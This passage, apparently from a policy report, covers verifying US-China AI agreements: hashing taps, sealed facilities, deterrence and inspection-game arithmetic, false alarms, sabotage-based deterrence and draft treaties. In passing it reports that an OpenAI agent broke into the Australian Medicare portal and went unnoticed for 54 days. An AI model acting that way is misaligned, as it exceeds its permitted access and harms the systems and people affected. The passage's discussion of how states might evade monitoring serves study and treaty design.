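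If the developer later produces a file that matches the hash, the inspectors know the file has not changed since the commitment, so the developer cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones they want to see. If a tap made the hash, the inspectors also know that exactly these data passed through the cable.

A matching hash does not prove that the records are true, because a file that was false from the beginning would also match, so the facility has to repeat the training. Hashes also cannot detect data that left by another route, so the system depends on guards, sealed rooms and searches for hidden transmitters. Someone still has to examine the model, data and code, because the hashes don't show whether the run was allowed.

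If the developer can't produce a file that matches its hash, it has failed the check outright. If the file matches but the repeated computation gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, because computers can get slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya thinks the facility could reproduce the rounding exactly if the developer recorded details such as its software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

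The two states must also trust the equipment, but Cankaya argues against trying to build a chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering its visible layout. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

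In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses its own processors and checks the other's. A passive splitter, in which two glass fibres touch, gives the host an exact copy of everything the inspecting state's tap sends. The host calculates the same hashes and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. It also retransmits the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. The inspecting state checks a copy of this new signal to make sure the host hasn't changed the hashes. In the sealed facility, computers belonging to the host, the inspecting state and a third party must all reach the same verdict before any result leaves.

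### Designs and tested parts

Cankaya presents this system as a draft for others to criticise on paper before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory. Many of its parts have existing counterparts, though most of these were built for easier jobs. The table draws on earlier work described by Cankaya and by Baker and colleagues.

| Part | What exists | What the AI version still needs |
|---|---|---|
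| Cameras and chip counts | Similar methods in nuclear inspections | Access, and records of chips already sold |
| Network taps | Commercial taps at stock exchanges and telecoms companies | Resistance to a hostile state, and tests on the fastest links |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A simpler version that nobody can reprogram |
| Exact repetition of AI work | A proof of concept with a model of 4 billion parameters | Much greater speed |
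| Sealed facility | Devices that check nuclear warheads and give only a yes or no | Enough computing power to repeat AI work, with the same secrecy |
| Automatic inspection of records | A demonstration in which an AI system told training from inference | Resistance to deliberate deception |

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give a detailed design for one part of a verification system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a research paper published at Oxford in April 2026. Their gateway would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre and overwrite any spare fields that could carry hidden messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

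The gateway would not directly stop secret work inside a data centre, such as running an undeclared model, but it would make it hard for staff to take the results out unnoticed. The design also focuses on finished models that serve customers. Separate work covers taps inside the cluster, which would be more useful for checking a training run.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the private data. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 checks would take less than three days. But the experiment covered only single passes through a finished model, which are far smaller and simpler than a frontier training run, and the method does not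 yet exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

The sources differ on how soon a full system could be ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Cankaya wants a system that countries could install within weeks or months, with ordinary components and for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Suitable taps and splitters exist, which supports Cankaya's hope of fast installation but is little evidence that the system would be secure. A state could buy the same components, secretly practise attacks on a copy and target the real system only once one worked.

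Scher and Thiergart suggest that until the missing technology is ready, more physical access could often replace it, but that access could expose secrets. One of their proposals would reveal much less than most. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data in an ordinary training run spread across many groups.

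Inspectors could apply this limit to the military's 15,000 chips by checking the cables, without seeing any code or data. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months for a run of 10²⁴ operations. The limit would be less effective against the kind of training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, because much of that work is generating answers, which needs little communication between groups.

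### When better analysis reveals more

Daley objects that better monitoring technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. The software that helps inspectors recognise a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking records. Even a series of reports containing only the word "passed" could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and repeated interruptions could show that its chips are unreliable. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI.

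The host therefore has to consider what a rival might learn later, as well as what it can learn now. If the host responds by providing less data, the inspecting state becomes less certain that the host is complying and asks for more access. The host then fears spying more and withholds more data, so a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

Advances in analysis shrink the room for agreement only if the ability to find secrets improves faster than the ability to catch violations. In the numerical example, a deal depended on how much the inspecting state gained in a conflict for every ten points of detection. If better analysis doubled both the detection and the leakage from the same records, inspectors could manage with half the access, and the prospects for a deal would not change. But the ability to find secrets could easily improve faster, because inspectors are looking for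 a few specified violations, while a rival can look for anything useful.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. The host would have to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they were not supposed to see. Independent experts would also test how much a rival could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other information.

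Cankaya's system does part of this. The host keeps the original data and sees a copy of every hash and verdict that leaves the building. Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheat would then have to deceive programs that nobody had written yet. But the same programs might reveal an honest host's secrets. The host would have some protection if both states had to approve each program before it ran in the sealed facility and the programs could release only a verdict.

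Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle but not end it. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from protecting a whole inspection system against a hostile state. Some information will always escape, and no filter inside a data centre can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could separate evidence of compliance from secrets well enough for rival states to monitor each other's frontier computing.

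## How states might act on uncertain evidence

With the methods described so far, a government could not be certain whether a rival is breaking an agreement. It would have to act on probabilities, and so would a state considering cheating. Whether imperfect monitoring is good enough depends on what both stand to gain or lose.

### When detection deters

Suppose a state gets a payoff of C if it complies, B if it cheats undetected and D if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)B + pD on average. The state does at least as well by complying when

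p ≥ (B − C)/(B − D).

Suppose a state values compliance at 0 and getting caught cheating at −5. If it values undetected cheating at 10, the chance of detection must be at least 67 percent (10/15) to deter it. If it values undetected cheating at 100, the chance must be at least 95 percent (100/105). A state that believes AI will bring a decisive advantage is therefore much harder to deter, even with the same inspectors and penalty.

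Under the mixed assumptions used earlier, observers had a 55 percent chance of finding a covert programme within two years and an 83 percent chance within ten. With a penalty of 5, a 55 percent chance of detection deters cheating only if the prize is worth about 6 or less, and an 83 percent chance only if it is worth about 24 or less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an 11 percent chance per round was enough to deter cheating, but a cheat in that game could never win permanently.

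An agreement can also change the other two payoffs. If the prize is worth 100, the penalty has to rise from 5 to 50 to bring the required chance of detection back down to 67 percent. Rewards for compliance, such as trade or shared technology, help most when the prize is small. With the penalty at 5, raising the payoff for compliance, C, from 0 to 5 lowers the required chance of detection from 67 to 33 percent for a prize of 10, but only from 95 to 90 percent for a prize of 100.

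Nobody knows how much a state would gain by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead wears away, and another in which the leader can entrench its position permanently. James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because it could not test the attack in the real world and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Leaders who accepted this argument would expect less benefit from cheating and less danger from a rival that cheated.

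*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models such beliefs. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they see in hurrying. If the risks look larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, but Washington and Beijing may not.

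### Detection in time

Detecting a breach helps only if other states can still take away what the violator has gained. Governments need enough warning time, between detecting the breach and the violator gaining a decisive advantage, to confirm the evidence, choose a response and carry it out.

Suppose cheating takes two years to succeed and an effective response takes one. Detection is then useful only in the first year, and under the same mixed assumptions the chance of detection in that year is 40 percent, compared with 55 percent over both years. A one-year response is not especially slow, since the arrest in the Supermicro case came about ten months after the alleged shipments.

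If a cheat caught too late keeps the whole prize, p in the formula has to be the chance that the rival both detects the breach and stops it in time. A 90 percent chance of detection and a 60 percent chance of a timely response give only 54 percent, which is too low to deter cheating even for a prize of 10. For a prize of 100, even certain detection would deter cheating only if the response worked at least 95 percent of the time.

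Some responses work much more slowly than others. Export controls don't affect chips that are already running, and a state that resumes its own AI development starts out behind its rival. Sabotage could work faster, but it might start a war.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines how quickly a country might move towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability. If this took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Outsiders are also worst at detecting this kind of advance, so it would probably come with the least warning.

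### Inspection games

The formula uses a fixed chance of detection, but inspectors choose when to look and a cheat tries to guess when they will. Game theorists study this contest with models called inspection games. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced them in 1962 and 1963 because the superpowers wanted to monitor their arms control agreements.

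In this invented example, the state's payoff is listed first. A visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always catches a breach, while a missed breach lowers it by 20.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| State cheats | −5, −1 | 10, −20 |

If the inspector always visited, the state would always comply and the visits would be a waste of money, but without any visits the state would cheat. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the inspector visits 67 percent of the time, which is the deterrence threshold for a prize of 10. The state cheats 5 percent of the time, because at that rate the inspector's average loss from staying away (5 percent of 20) equals the cost of a visit.

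If the prize rises to 100, the inspector has to visit 95 percent of the time, but the state still cheats 5 percent of the time because its rate of cheating depends only on the inspector's costs. Halving the cost of a visit would halve that rate, which is a good argument for developing cheap ways to check chips.

The inspector can do better by committing to a rate of visits in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the state will comply as long as any inspections remain. A treaty can provide that commitment by fixing the number of visits and requiring random dates.

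In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the state can count how many are left. With two periods and one visit, the state can safely cheat in the second period if the inspector visits in the first. If the inspector always saves the visit, the state can cheat in the first period. The inspector's best choice is to visit in the first period 40 percent of the time, which still leaves the state with an average gain of 4. *Recursive Inspection Games* extends this to a state that cheats repeatedly for growing rewards, such as one that diverts nuclear material until it has enough for a bomb. A covert AI programme could grow in the same way, one training run at a time. Continuous measurement avoids this problem because there is never a period when the state knows it is unobserved.

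### False alarms

In those examples, inspectors never accused a complying state. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect" inspection games, in which inspectors can raise false alarms or miss breaches. For AI, false alarms could be as dangerous as missed breaches.

Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of cheating in any year. Monitoring raises an alarm in 80 percent of the years when it cheats and 10 percent of the years when it does not. In 1,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 50, producing 40 correct alarms, and comply in 950, producing 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be correct. The absence of an alarm would be much more reliable, since the rival would have cheated in only 10 of the 865 years without one (about 1 percent).

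| Chance of cheating beforehand | Breaches that raise an alarm | False alarms when the state complies | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

When cheating is rare, cutting false alarms makes an alarm much more credible, but catching more breaches adds little. Adding sources of information can make alarms less credible. In the earlier example, each of four independent channels has a 30 percent chance of exposing a covert programme. If each also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of years when there is no such programme, using all four instead of one raises the chance of detection from 30 to 76 percent but lowers the share of alarms that are real from 24 to 18 percent.

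A government can avoid this by waiting for confirmation from a second source. In the original example, a second alarm of the same quality would raise the chance of a real breach from 30 to 77 percent if the two sources' errors are independent. If the same shipment of chips triggered both alarms, the second adds very little evidence.

How a government should respond to a 30 percent chance of a breach depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If an attack would certainly stop a breach, attacking has the lower expected harm when the chance of a breach exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from attacking an innocent rival and M is the harm from ignoring a guilty one. At 30 percent, a government would have reason to attack if it thought a missed breach was more than about 2.4 times as bad as a mistaken attack. If it thought a missed breach was 20 times as bad, the threshold would fall to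 4.8 percent, which is below its initial estimate of 5 percent. It would then have reason to attack even before an alarm, unless a year without one lowered its estimate below the threshold.

A less drastic response is to investigate. If inspectors visited the site of each of the 135 alarms, and their visits confirmed 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly confirmed 2 percent of false alarms, about 38 accusations would remain, 36 of them correct. But visits take time and need the rival's cooperation, and a government that expects very little warning may not think it can wait.

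False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If every alarm led to the penalty, a state that complied would have a 65 percent chance of being penalized at least once in ten years, and it might decide to leave the agreement. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a prize of 10 would also rise from 67 to 70 percent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring a sprint with sabotage, the fastest of these responses. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate others with AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

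Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing for dominance would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the state subdue the others. Its rivals would therefore act before the project succeeded. Large data centres are hard to defend, and burying them would make construction take three to five times as long. A state that expects its project to fail has little reason to begin it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position, even without a negotiated agreement.

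In the deterrence formula, MAIM removes the gain from cheating instead of only punishing it. It also needs less warning time than sanctions would. However, it makes false alarms much more harmful. With the example monitor, seven in ten acts of sabotage would hit a state that had done nothing wrong. MAIM's escalation ladder runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. The paper describes physical strikes as probably unnecessary, but a state sabotaged by mistake would decide for itself how far to escalate.

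Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that states can observe each other well enough for this. His four objections are:

1. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested.
2. A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to recognise it and respond.
3. Development is spread over many companies and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, while China's closed system makes its laboratories hard to infiltrate.
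4. Spying can itself cause escalation, because a rival cannot easily tell monitoring from an attempt to steal its technology. States may also spread disinformation to hide their progress.

In his example of a false alarm, China buys large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a sprint to develop AI. He also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it looks close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first.

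Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a reply to critics. The original paper, which came out before Arnold's critique, already partly answers several of these points. On the first, it reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its test results. This correlation supports monitoring chips, but it does not show how far a state could get with better algorithms on the same chips. On the second, the paper relies on spying, which it says is easy at most AI companies. It also predicts that AI inspectors that reveal only a verdict will help once development needs less centralisation, but it describes this idea as speculative.

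It answers the fourth objection best. States would agree in advance what each step on the escalation ladder meant, and would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections so they would not depend on spying alone. This would reduce false alarms but bring back the problem of inspecting a data centre without exposing its secrets. A government under threat of sabotage might be even less willing to show a rival where its equipment was and how it worked.

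Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that no obvious threshold would tell them when to attack. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

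### The Two Moonshots exercises

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a confirmed AI sprint, but researchers at RAND have simulated the decision in an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise, in which participants advised the US president in a discussion led by a mock national security adviser. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming that it had already reached AGI.

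Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically believable, and they wanted the government to get better at making such judgements. The evidence on data centres would have helped them assess the timetable. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment and buildings cost $38 billion per gigawatt, so $200 billion would buy about 5 GW. But new data centres usually take more than a year to build, so a programme with a 12-month deadline would have to rely mainly on chips that China already had.

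The participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

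These exercises are weak evidence of what a real government would do, because the participants faced no consequences and all six runs used the same scenario. But as the deterrence formula predicts, people who read the same intelligence chose different responses because they disagreed about the size of the prize and the time left to act. More accurate intelligence about China's programme would not have settled either disagreement.

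### Making a breach less dangerous

Governments could also try to make a rival's breach less damaging, so that they do not have to react to every alarm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

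Mazarr's version adds formal promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. It also includes protection for power grids and other essential systems. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete control. If he is wrong, resilience might not be enough.

Resilience makes uncertain evidence less dangerous. If it cut a cheater's gain from 100 to 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 95 to 67 percent. If it made a missed breach twice as bad as a mistaken attack, instead of 20 times as bad, the probability of a breach needed to justify an attack would rise from 4.8 to 33 percent, and the 30 percent alarm would no longer be enough.

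But resilience can conflict with verification. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack. A rival would find it harder to count chips in hidden, scattered sites and might suspect a covert programme. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their data centres, partly because even rumours of such work could frighten a rival. Resilience against foreign attack would also do little to stop a state from losing control of its own AI.

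### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which more information makes states less safe. Verification proposals usually rely on the opposite assumption.

In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

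Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would make winning worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s on average, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gives up only when s is no higher than Δ/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 must accept an 80 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead, while one with a lead of 1 can be completely safe. Learning that the race is close thus gives the leader a reason to cut safety.

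The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity. A higher μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| μ | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but real states competing in AI know at least something about their own capabilities. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful, and it depends on enmity. If e falls to 0.5 and μ is 1, sharing information lowers the chance of disaster from 56 percent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42 percent, when each knows both teams' capabilities.

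In this model, knowing a rival's position increases the danger under fairly specific assumptions. Cutting safety has to make a team faster, and a small lead has to guarantee victory. The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot agree on restraint. Either enmity or the importance of skill also has to be high enough.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the second assumption by letting luck affect who wins. The chance that state i beats state j is

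e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, k is capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10. Shared knowledge has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. The Manhattan Project shows how ignorance can also drive a race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

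In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risks. Governments might be more careful, because an AI disaster could harm both countries, whereas a participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their pace while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both face a growing risk of disaster if either gets too far ahead of that research. When the danger and other conditions are in a middle range, the firms may end up either racing or holding back together. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them.

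In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two rivals that discover they are level can only respond by cutting safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's they can also slow down and watch whether the other does the same. If two governments compared their best unreleased AI systems before they had agreed on how fast to develop AI, they could therefore make the race more dangerous, but the same comparison might help them maintain an existing agreement.

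## Which agreements could be verified well enough

No arms control agreement can rule out undetected cheating, so a government that insisted on certainty would never sign one. Verification is adequate when the remaining uncertainty is low enough for a government to sign. Experts can estimate that uncertainty, but political leaders decide how much to accept.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the ban they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political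 judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

An invented example shows how much the four extra visits might have helped. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors always recognised a test when they visited its site. Three random visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. If better instruments cut the number of ambiguous tremors to 20, still including the five tests, three visits would have a 60 percent chance and seven would have a 92 percent chance. In this example, better seismology would have helped Washington about as much as winning the argument over visits, but officials would still have had to judge whether a 60 percent chance was enough.

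Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban used real technical uncertainty to argue against it. A state could in principle muffle the seismic signal of an underground test, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult the evasion would be and what a state would lose if caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science alone.

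Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. They would also need to agree on how to count a run spread over several sites. The illustrative figures for covert programmes show how far apart the two sides could be. A supporter could assume that every programme has a 40 percent chance of discovery each year and claim a 92 percent chance of finding one within five years. An opponent could consider only well-hidden programmes, which have a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, and put the five-year chance at 41 percent.

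To narrow such disputes, Daley wants rivals to test verification methods before their negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a country might cheat and publishing ranges of uncertainty. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the comprehensive test ban's verification system. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government and industry jointly build prototypes, hardware for testing them and a fully verifiable data centre. But American tests alone might not convince Beijing, and the institute also recommended extending the American lead in AI.

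### Five possible agreements

The table ranks five agreements by how much observers would have to see.

| Agreement | What observers have to see | Breach that is hardest to detect | Would undetected cheating matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of serious AI incidents | Enough of the other country's AI work to notice a missing report | An incident that the state conceals, or that its companies have not noticed | Little, unless a rival treats silence as reassurance |
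| Declaration of large training runs | Every large cluster, and roughly how much work it does | A large run on undeclared chips | Somewhat: the rival loses warning but has not slowed down |
| Compute threshold | The size of each run, and whether separate runs contribute to one model | Several runs below the limit that together build one model | A lot if the limit is low, less if it is high |
| Slowdown of research | Experiments, code, and the work of researchers and AI agents | A better method that a small team finds and keeps secret | A great deal, because nobody can take the knowledge back |
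| Halt | All of the above, down to small groups of chips | Research on a few chips with a model saved before the halt | Most of all, because everyone else is standing still |

The stricter agreements, towards the bottom of the table, are harder to observe. Successful cheating also tends to gain more under them, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection. With the penalty of 5 used in the earlier examples, deterring a breach worth 1 to the cheat takes only a 17 percent chance of detection, while deterring one worth 100 takes 95 percent.

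Incident notification ranks first because a government can benefit from it without trusting the other side. The government gains from any honest warning and is no worse off than before if none comes. But a missing report doesn't prove cheating, because the other side may not know about the incident yet. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, so the US government could not have reported the incident during that time.

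A declaration agreement would be more useful. In Daley's version, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading country that expected this would lose part of its advantage by giving warning, so the country in front may have the least reason to sign.

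A hidden programme matters less under a high compute limit. In 100 days, the 500,000 hidden H100e in Plan A's storyline could do 1,700 times as much computing as a limit of 10²⁴ allows in one run, but only 1.7 times as much as a limit of 10²⁷ allows. Under a limit of 10²⁸, they would need about 19 months to complete the largest lawful run. A government could therefore accept weaker verification under a high limit, but that limit would also let lawful developers build more dangerous models.

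A low limit also applies to many more organisations. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. A run of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million.

There is no obvious unit for measuring a slowdown of research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies use, for example, 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. Inspectors could count the chips in each group. However, an AI agent doing research can look much like one serving a customer, and the amount of research would still grow as companies added chips. In the discussion of the *AI 2040* announcement, one participant preferred to slow research by severely restricting the supply of chips. Inspectors can measure that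 supply, unlike the pace of research. The participant thought the restriction might gain 15 to 30 years but gave no calculation.

A halt is the hardest agreement to verify across a whole country, but at a known data centre it may be easier to check than a threshold. Any large training run would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to measure how large a run was. They could limit the connections between groups of chips so that the site could do little except serve finished models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a temporary halt of this kind, during which governments would negotiate more detailed rules. The remaining danger would come mainly from sites inspectors did not know about.

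### What the Oxford study found

In 2025, a large group led from Oxford made a similar comparison in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable immediately? | After five years of serious effort? |
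|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which treaties might also have to cover. They still concluded that states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years. One of their schemes combines verification hardware with a facility that both sides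 have checked, much like the system of taps and sealed rooms described earlier.

That is encouraging for declarations and compute thresholds, but the "yes" in the table depends on the five years of effort. Much of the equipment described earlier still exists only as designs or small prototypes. The study's conclusions are also firmer about what a data centre computes than about sudden emergencies. Two governments can set up a telephone line in a week, but a system that automatically detects emergencies in each other's computers might not be ready in five years.

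Limits on AI in weapons and other mobile devices are harder to verify than limits on AI in data centres. Inspectors can return to the same data centre many times, but a drone moves around. States would also be reluctant to let a rival examine a drone's software in detail, because it may reveal how their army intends to fight. Even if both governments find it easier to announce an agreement about how armed forces use AI, it may therefore be much harder to verify than one about how companies train AI.

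### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes something close to a halt in AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better technology was ready.

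MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The draft allows 16 H100s at an unmonitored site. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored group of chips poses little risk of a forbidden run. But it could reach 10²² operations, where runs begin to require approval, in about 18 days.

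According to the draft, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. The coalition would therefore use export controls and sanctions against states that stayed outside it and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. Verification would have to be global, even though the United States and China would run it.

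MIRI acknowledges that the draft agreement would give up the American lead, harm the AI industry and risk exposing sensitive information. In late 2025, it believed the measures would be technically sufficient if states adopted them immediately, but warned that better AI or new methods could weaken them. The measures may already be weakening. The draft would forbid repeating DeepSeek-R1's training, but if the computation needed falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, training an equally good model would take only about 1.4 × 10²³ operations by December 2026, which the draft would allow with approval.

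MIRI also says the political will for its agreement does not exist, and proposes reaching the agreement in stages. An early stage could be useful without meeting the standard a halt would require. For example, governments could register chips and declare large training runs while they learned how reliable the inspections were.

### Plan A as a deal

Plan A would let AI development continue under joint supervision. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Both countries would accept the same limit on AI capability and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and work on making more advanced systems safe.

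Companies would also have to publish how they trained their models, though customers' conversations could remain private. The post *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way governments would decide what to regulate. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, money would not be a serious obstacle. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate of one or two years for preparing the technology.

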